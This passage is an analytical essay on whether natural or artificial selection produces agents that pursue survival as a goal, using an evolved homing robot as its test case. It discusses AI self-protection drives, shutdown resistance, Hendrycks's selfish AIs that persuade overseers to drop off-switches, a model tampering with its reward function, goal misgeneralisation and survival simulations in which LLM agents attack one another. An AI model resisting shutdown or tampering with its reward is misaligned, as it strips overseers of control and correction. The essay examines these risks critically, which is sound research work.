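Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about a different kind of agent. By a world model they mean an approximation of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Their theorem has several premises:

- The environment has a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
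- The agent observes the state fully.
- It receives a goal as an input and chooses its actions accordingly.
- It is competent at a wide range of goals, including sequences of up to n sub-goals. For each one, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can work out P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

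The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. A competent agent tends to pursue the one it is more likely to achieve, so a series of such choices narrows down the probability, P. If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect at sequences of 51 sub-goals, the error in the estimate is at most 0.1, and with 201 sub-goals it is at most 0.05. In a test environment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

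The homing robot falls far short of these premises. Its sensors gave it only a partial view, and its network had no input for a goal, so nobody could instruct it to visit one corner and then another. Its battery level switched it between roaming and going home, but two built-in behaviours are not a wide range of goals. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a predictive model in this robot, though it doesn't rule one out.

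Richens and colleagues also prove that agents need no world model if they pursue only goals that they must reach with their next action. Homing takes several steps, so this result doesn't apply to the robot either.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main theorem to agents that do not observe everything and shows that a narrower range of goals is enough. The extension weakens the objection about the robot's sensors, but the theorem still applies only to agents that can pursue different goals on request.

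Richens and colleagues suggest that survival could favour a predictive model when an animal faces many different navigation tasks and might die if it fails at one. Such an animal would have to be good at the tasks without practice, and by their theorem it would then need a model. The homing robot, however, faced a single task, and its charger stayed under the same light for all 240 generations.

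## Whether selection for survival produces a goal of surviving

Floreano and Mondada call straight driving, finding the charger and returning on time "sub-goals created by the agent itself". This suggests a more general argument that selection favours whatever makes an agent live longer, so agents acquire sub-goals that serve their survival. By this argument, an agent with such sub-goals is in effect trying to survive, and will keep trying when its surroundings change.

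### What selection favoured in the arena

In the 1996 experiment, selection did not favour long life by itself, since a robot that stayed on the charger would have left few offspring. Floreano therefore describes homing as serving a "final goal" of keeping the wheels turning for as long as possible without hitting walls. On that description, staying alive by recharging is a means to keep driving.

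The best robot's behaviour is evidence that survival was not its main goal. It left the charger after every recharge, although staying there would have kept it alive until the trial ended, and it returned with so little energy that a small mistake would have killed it. An agent that cared above all about surviving would have stayed on the charger, or at least returned earlier. The robot might still have had the lesser goal of recharging when its battery was low.

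Selecting robots for longer survival would remove the reward for leaving the charger, but it would not show whether the robots had a goal of surviving. To do well, a robot would only need to drive to the light and stop when the floor turned black. An observer couldn't tell whether it had stopped because the floor was black or because stopping there would keep it alive.

### Goals and adaptations

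In a weak sense, anything that reliably reaches an outcome from many starting points has that outcome as a goal. The homing robot had a goal in this sense, since it reached the lit corner from most of the arena when its battery was low. In a stronger sense, an agent has a goal only if it chooses actions because it expects them to produce the outcome. Such an agent can look for another way when the usual one fails. Floreano and Mondada's list includes driving straight, which is hard to count as a goal in the stronger sense.

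Selection produced the robot's behaviour over 240 generations, so it is also misleading to say that the robot created its sub-goals. The connection strengths in its network never changed during its life, and the network had no input for the score, so the robot could not have worked out what would raise its fitness.

Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, draw the same distinction for animals and people, describing individual organisms as "adaptation-executers", not "fitness-maximizers". Natural selection built an animal's mechanisms by favouring ancestors in which they worked, and those mechanisms now respond to whatever the animal meets. Selection cannot adjust one individual's behaviour to one situation. If a woman salts her eggs, Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how it matched how much salt people needed and could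 find in the Pleistocene, rather than how salting her eggs raises her fitness.

They accept that some of these mechanisms probably work by pursuing goals, but they expect the goals to be immediate, such as "stay warm" or "protect your infant". They think it is probably impossible to build a goal like having as many offspring as possible into any computational system. Their argument doesn't depend on a claim that strong. Such goals are at least rare, probably because an animal can feel cold at once, whereas the effect of an action on its number of descendants takes generations to appear.

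Eliezer Yudkowsky took up the idea in his 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. Human taste buds evolved when sugar and fat were scarce, and people still crave both in countries where extra calories do harm. Someone who set out to spread their genes would not eat a cookie unless they were starving. Yudkowsky compares taste buds to a Phillips screwdriver, which will not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw because its purpose existed only in the designer's mind. Similarly, homing evolved because recharging was beneficial, but the robot's network need not represent that benefit.

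One objection is that an animal can execute adaptations and pursue goals at the same time. A chess program only executes instructions, but by executing them it compares positions and picks the better ones. An adaptation could likewise be a mechanism that predicts dangers and chooses the safest action, and an animal that executed it would be trying to survive. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* makes the related point that evolution gave simple organisms fixed behaviours, such as growing towards light, but gave more complicated animals drives such as hunger, which they have to find their own ways of satisfying. A hungry person can work out how to open a fridge, even though fridges did not exist when hunger evolved.

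Survival is a more plausible goal than fitness, because an animal can sense many threats in time to react. But several drives can keep an animal alive even if none of them has survival as its goal. Hunger, thirst and pain each respond to a particular kind of danger. If an agent avoided a danger that triggered none of its drives, that would be evidence of a general goal of surviving. People do this when they buy carbon monoxide detectors, because they know the gas can kill them even though they can't smell it and no instinct warns them of it.

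### The moved light as a test

In Floreano's re-adaptation study, the homing robot faced an arrangement its ancestors had never encountered, with the lamps in another corner but the charging area in its original place. The robot stayed near the lamps until its energy ran out. The response that had kept its ancestors alive now led it away from the charger, as one would expect if it was simply executing an adaptation.

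The robot was therefore tracking the light from a distance, but the colour of the floor seems to have mattered too once the robot was close. Floreano suggests that the robot searched the lit corner in wider paths because it was looking for the black surface.

The test is less decisive about whether the robot had a goal. An agent that wanted to recharge, but mistakenly took the light as a sign of the charger, would have driven to the same corner. The difference should appear after it fails to recharge there, because an agent with that goal would give up on the lit corner and try somewhere else.

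The robot did not search elsewhere for the charging area, but it may not have had time. It normally reached the charging area with about five steps of energy left, enough to travel roughly 15 centimetres at top speed, and the nearest other corner was about 30 centimetres away. A better test would give the robot enough energy to search the rest of the arena after finding no charging area at the light. Even a robot that passed might be following a fixed rule such as "if the floor under the light isn't black, follow the wall". With this rule, it would find the charging area in any corner but miss it if it were a different colour. The more kinds of change an agent can cope with, the more reason there is to say that it pursues survival or recharging as a goal, rather than following a fixed rule.

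The population, by contrast, recovered once evolution resumed. The best robots recovered fastest when the lamps stood diagonally opposite the charger, and Floreano suggests that changing a few important connections was enough to reverse the response of robots that already homed well. The population's average recovered no faster with this arrangement than with the others. Floreano says that the knowledge was stored in the population. No robot had to discover that the light had moved, because robots that went to the wrong corner left fewer offspring.

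In *Evolution of Adaptive Synapses*, Urzelai and Floreano later tried to give individual robots some of this flexibility. They evolved rules for changing a robot's connections as it moves, rather than the connection strengths themselves. Such a robot might learn during its lifetime that a different cue marks the charger. It would still learn only what its inherited rules allowed, and those rules need not refer to survival.

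Machine-learning researchers call a similar failure goal misgeneralisation. A trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something that coincided with success during training. The best-known demonstration, by Langosco and colleagues in 2022, used the platform game CoinRun. They rewarded agents for reaching a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents still ran and jumped skilfully to the end, often passing the coin on the way. Varying the coin's position in some training levels reduced the problem. In both experiments, whatever brought success had always appeared together with whatever marked its location in the original surroundings.

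### Survival as a means to other ends

An agent might also protect itself without having been selected for survival. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro expects one of these, a drive towards self-protection, to make systems try to prevent harm to themselves.

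The reasoning works for almost any goal. Suppose a system's only goal is to deliver parcels, and it expects to deliver 100 more if it keeps running. If nobody would replace it, switching it off would mean 100 fewer deliveries, so it has a reason to avoid that. If a replacement would deliver 90, staying on adds only 10 deliveries. If the replacement would deliver 120, the system serves its goal better by letting itself be switched off. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives a similar exception, in which the less capable of two AIs with the same goals destroys itself so that the stronger one can take control.

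A survival drive produced by selection would not depend on the agent calculating that survival serves its other goals. It could persist when survival no longer served any other purpose, as the taste for sugar has persisted where sugar is plentiful. It would also require no foresight. The homing robot could turn back when its battery was low without predicting what would happen otherwise. Omohundro's argument requires an agent that has a goal, can model its own future and can compare outcomes, but it does not require a history of selection. There is no good evidence that the homing robot could predict the results of its actions, so its behaviour neither supports nor undermines his argument.

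Designers can blur the line between survival as a means and survival as an end by rewarding survival directly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with what they think will help them get it. The survival bonuses in *Learning to Locomote* are an example. When the bonus was too large, the score rewarded survival as an end in itself. The score alone cannot show whether the walker's network represented survival as a goal or had only acquired habits that collected the bonus.

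### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will meet the conditions for natural selection: they will vary, retain some traits from one version to the next, and differ in how well they spread. In his illustrative story, companies give their AI agents different goals and constraints. An agent that must avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, so it tends to perform better, and competitors copy it. Generations of AI systems could follow one another within minutes, allowing many rounds of selection. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish.

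*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's paper, defines selfish traits as ones that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. For example, it counts AIs as selfish if they help people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret, because people then have less control. By this definition, a system can be selfish without wanting anything. Hendrycks goes further and expects the successful agents to have "no motivation to cooperate with humans". But the spread of those agents would not show that they lacked this motivation, just as the spread of homing robots did not show that the robots wanted to survive.

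Hendrycks could reply that if systems that weaken human control keep spreading, people are in danger whatever the systems want. That is a fair point about the risk, but it gives up the claim that selection produces a motive. To explain self-preservation in particular, he gives the same kind of reason as Omohundro, that an agent can achieve its goals only if it continues to function. In that argument, selection spreads capable agents that have goals, and those goals give the agents a motive to stay in operation.

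The evolutionary success of a commercial AI system depends on people continuing to copy its design, which can happen even if individual running copies are switched off. Suppose 1,000 firms use an assistant that shuts down on request and 1,000 use one that resists. If a tenth of the resisting assistant's remaining users switch to the other each year and nobody switches back, it will lose about 65 per cent of its users in ten years, however strongly each copy resists shutdown. Hendrycks expects self-preserving agents to avoid such losses by persuading their overseers that off-switches are a needless liability. Which outcome is more likely depends on whether users notice the resistance and remain free to switch.

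Hammond, Chan and colleagues are more cautious in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). They identify gradient descent on a training objective as the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. They think pressure from developers and users, who keep some systems and discard others, could become more relevant in future.

Unlike selection in the arena, gradient descent does not require any individual to die or leave offspring. It repeatedly makes small changes to a network's connection strengths, each calculated to improve performance on the objective. When a training episode ends, the same network goes on to the next one with slightly altered connections. Longer episodes improve its results only if the objective adds up rewards over time, so ordinary training does not automatically favour longer survival.

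Hammond and colleagues also discuss how training might produce undesirable dispositions, such as aggression or vengefulness. Competition could favour them, for example if developers select systems by their performance relative to others. Models could also learn them from human data, since models trained on people's writing can acquire people's biases. By the same reasoning, a model could pick up a concern with survival from human writing without any selection for longer survival.

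### Selecting for something and getting an agent that wants it

Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argues in his 2022 essay on reinforcement learning, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that we can't infer what a trained system wants from what its training selects for. Suppose a person presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, such as those for recognising rubbish and reaching for it. It can't strengthen button-seeking thoughts unless the AI was already acting for the sake of the button.

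TurnTrout then considers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. He replies that selecting for something does not in general produce an agent that pursues it, since evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce organisms that aim at it. He also gives an example similar to the moved lamps. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects equally for reaching red objects. Likewise, selecting for a longer life in the arena selected equally for driving to the light on a low battery.

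This refutes the inference but, as TurnTrout acknowledges, does not show that its conclusion is false. His essay is also mainly about policy-gradient methods that adjust behaviour directly, without planning ahead in a model of the world. He accepts that AIXI, an idealised planning agent, would pursue reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an opposing view from the writer gwern, who holds that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms optimise for reward. It also asks for proofs or experiments that would show when this is true.

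In a later essay, TurnTrout withdraws his argument that a system would not know about reward early in training, and so would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. Language models learn the concept from text before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that a system will pursue reward for its own sake, although he still predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't produce this spontaneously. The same correction applies to survival, because language models have also read about death and shutdown. Training could strengthen their existing thoughts about staying in operation, whereas evolution would first have had to produce the concept in the homing robot.

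As evidence for his prediction, TurnTrout cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gradually nudged its model Claude towards altering its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. The result is about reward, so it bears only indirectly on survival. TurnTrout also warns against inferring a model's motives from its written reasoning. A model that writes about getting higher reward may be using the word loosely, repeating a pattern from its training text, seeking reward for some other purpose or valuing reward itself. A model that writes about wanting to survive is just as hard to interpret.

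He proposes to call a system a reward optimiser only if, among other conditions, it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. A similar test for survival would let an agent either finish its task and be shut down, or keep running and leave the task unfinished. An agent that valued survival only for the sake of the task should finish it, whereas one that valued survival for its own sake should keep running. The test would have to cover many tasks, since any single choice could have another explanation.

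Quintin Pope, a researcher whose conversations with TurnTrout shaped the 2022 essay, says an AI might still want control of the reward button, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it would not endorse. He regards this as seeking power rather than reward. His reasoning is close to Omohundro's, and TurnTrout's argument about selection does not rule it out.

Pope has also objected to using human evolution to predict how AI systems will behave. Evolution selects genomes, and a human genome mostly sets up how the brain learns, whereas training adjusts the network that produces the behaviour. The objection applies less to the homing robot, because its genome directly listed its connection strengths and it learned nothing during its life. The robot's network still differs from a language model in size and in how it was changed, since mutation altered its connections blindly and gradient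 descent calculates each change.

These differences also matter less for TurnTrout's use of evolution than for predicting what a trained AI system will pursue. He needs only one case in which selection for something failed to produce agents that pursue it. A prediction would require showing that the system's training resembles evolution in the relevant ways.

### Survival simulations with language models

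Experiments that put language models into simulated worlds where they can die may provide only indirect evidence on this question. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) placed 16 agents on a 9-by-9 grid. Each agent used food every turn and died when it ran out. It could move, gather food, attack, trade, rest or train an attribute such as strength. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model by then, chose each agent's actions from a description of that agent's situation, with no advice on strategy.

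Pasichnyk varied how much food each agent needed per turn and kept the supply constant. Eight sources each grew three units per turn, and this total of 24 units limited how many agents the world could support. The table shows the calculated limit beside the results.

| Food needed per turn | Agents the supply could feed | Survivors | Turns played | Trades | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two games) | 12 | 3 and 4 | 60 | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 |
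| 4 | 6 | 2 | 60 | 12 | 63 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 60 | 29 | 61 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 58 | 16 | 39 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 8 | 19 |

Pasichnyk emphasises that trading peaked at a need of five units, and compares this with the Yerkes-Dodson law, a finding in psychology that performance is best under moderate stress. But the peak comes from a single game, and the number of trades fell after it partly because the agents died so soon. Per action, the agents traded more often under the harshest of these conditions than under the mildest. At a need of seven units, they completed 8 trades in 201 actions, or about 4 per 100, compared with fewer than 2 per 100 at a need of two.

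The agents were also not very good at staying alive. Even when each needed only two units, no more than four survived in a world that could have fed 12.

In another game, Pasichnyk let agents reproduce. Eight "providers" could propose to eight "choosers", which used up food and tokens for both. Seventeen attempts produced three offspring, and no agent attacked another. Pasichnyk attributes the lack of attacks to competition for mates. But this was again a single game, and it also had a smaller grid, fewer turns and different actions, any of which might have contributed.

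None of this behaviour is evidence of selection within the simulation. One model with fixed connection strengths made every agent's decisions. In the games summarised in the table, no agent left offspring, and each game started afresh. Death changed which agents remained but could not make later agents more inclined to survive, because agents inherited no differences in how they made decisions. In the game with reproduction, offspring inherited a mix of their parents' attributes, with some mutation, but the same model still controlled them.

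Pasichnyk acknowledges that the model's earlier training determined all the behaviour, and compares that training to genetic memory because it contains a long record of human strategies. The comparison is reasonable if it is not taken to mean that the model's own ancestors survived by using those strategies. An agent that gathers food when its supply is low may be doing what a character in a story, or a player in a game, would do. This could still matter for safety, since a system that resisted shutdown because its training text included characters who did so would be just as hard to switch off.

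Pasichnyk also cites a 2025 study by Xie and colleagues in which GPT-4o and Gemini agents attacked others at rates above 80 per cent when resources were scarce. He describes this as a survival instinct. Both models had already been trained on human writing before the simulation, so we cannot tell from the attacks alone where the behaviour came from.

Selection can act on language-model agents if they pass something on. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which later agents could inherit successful strategies for a repeated cooperation game. Claude populations cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout. GPT-4 populations began at about 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini populations often fell below 60 per cent. Selection in this experiment favoured success in the game, not longer survival. The differences between models suggest that earlier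 training still had a large influence on the outcome.

The agents that Bejjani and colleagues evolved on a simulated beach in 2025 are better suited to the question because their networks differed, offspring inherited them with small changes, and agents that died early left fewer descendants. Some of these agents used a compass to return from the land to the water. A test similar to moving the lamps would be to put the sea on the opposite side for agents that had evolved this ability. Agents that only followed the compass would walk further inland and die of thirst. If some turned round when they failed to find water, that would be evidence that they were pursuing water, though still not that they were pursuing survival.
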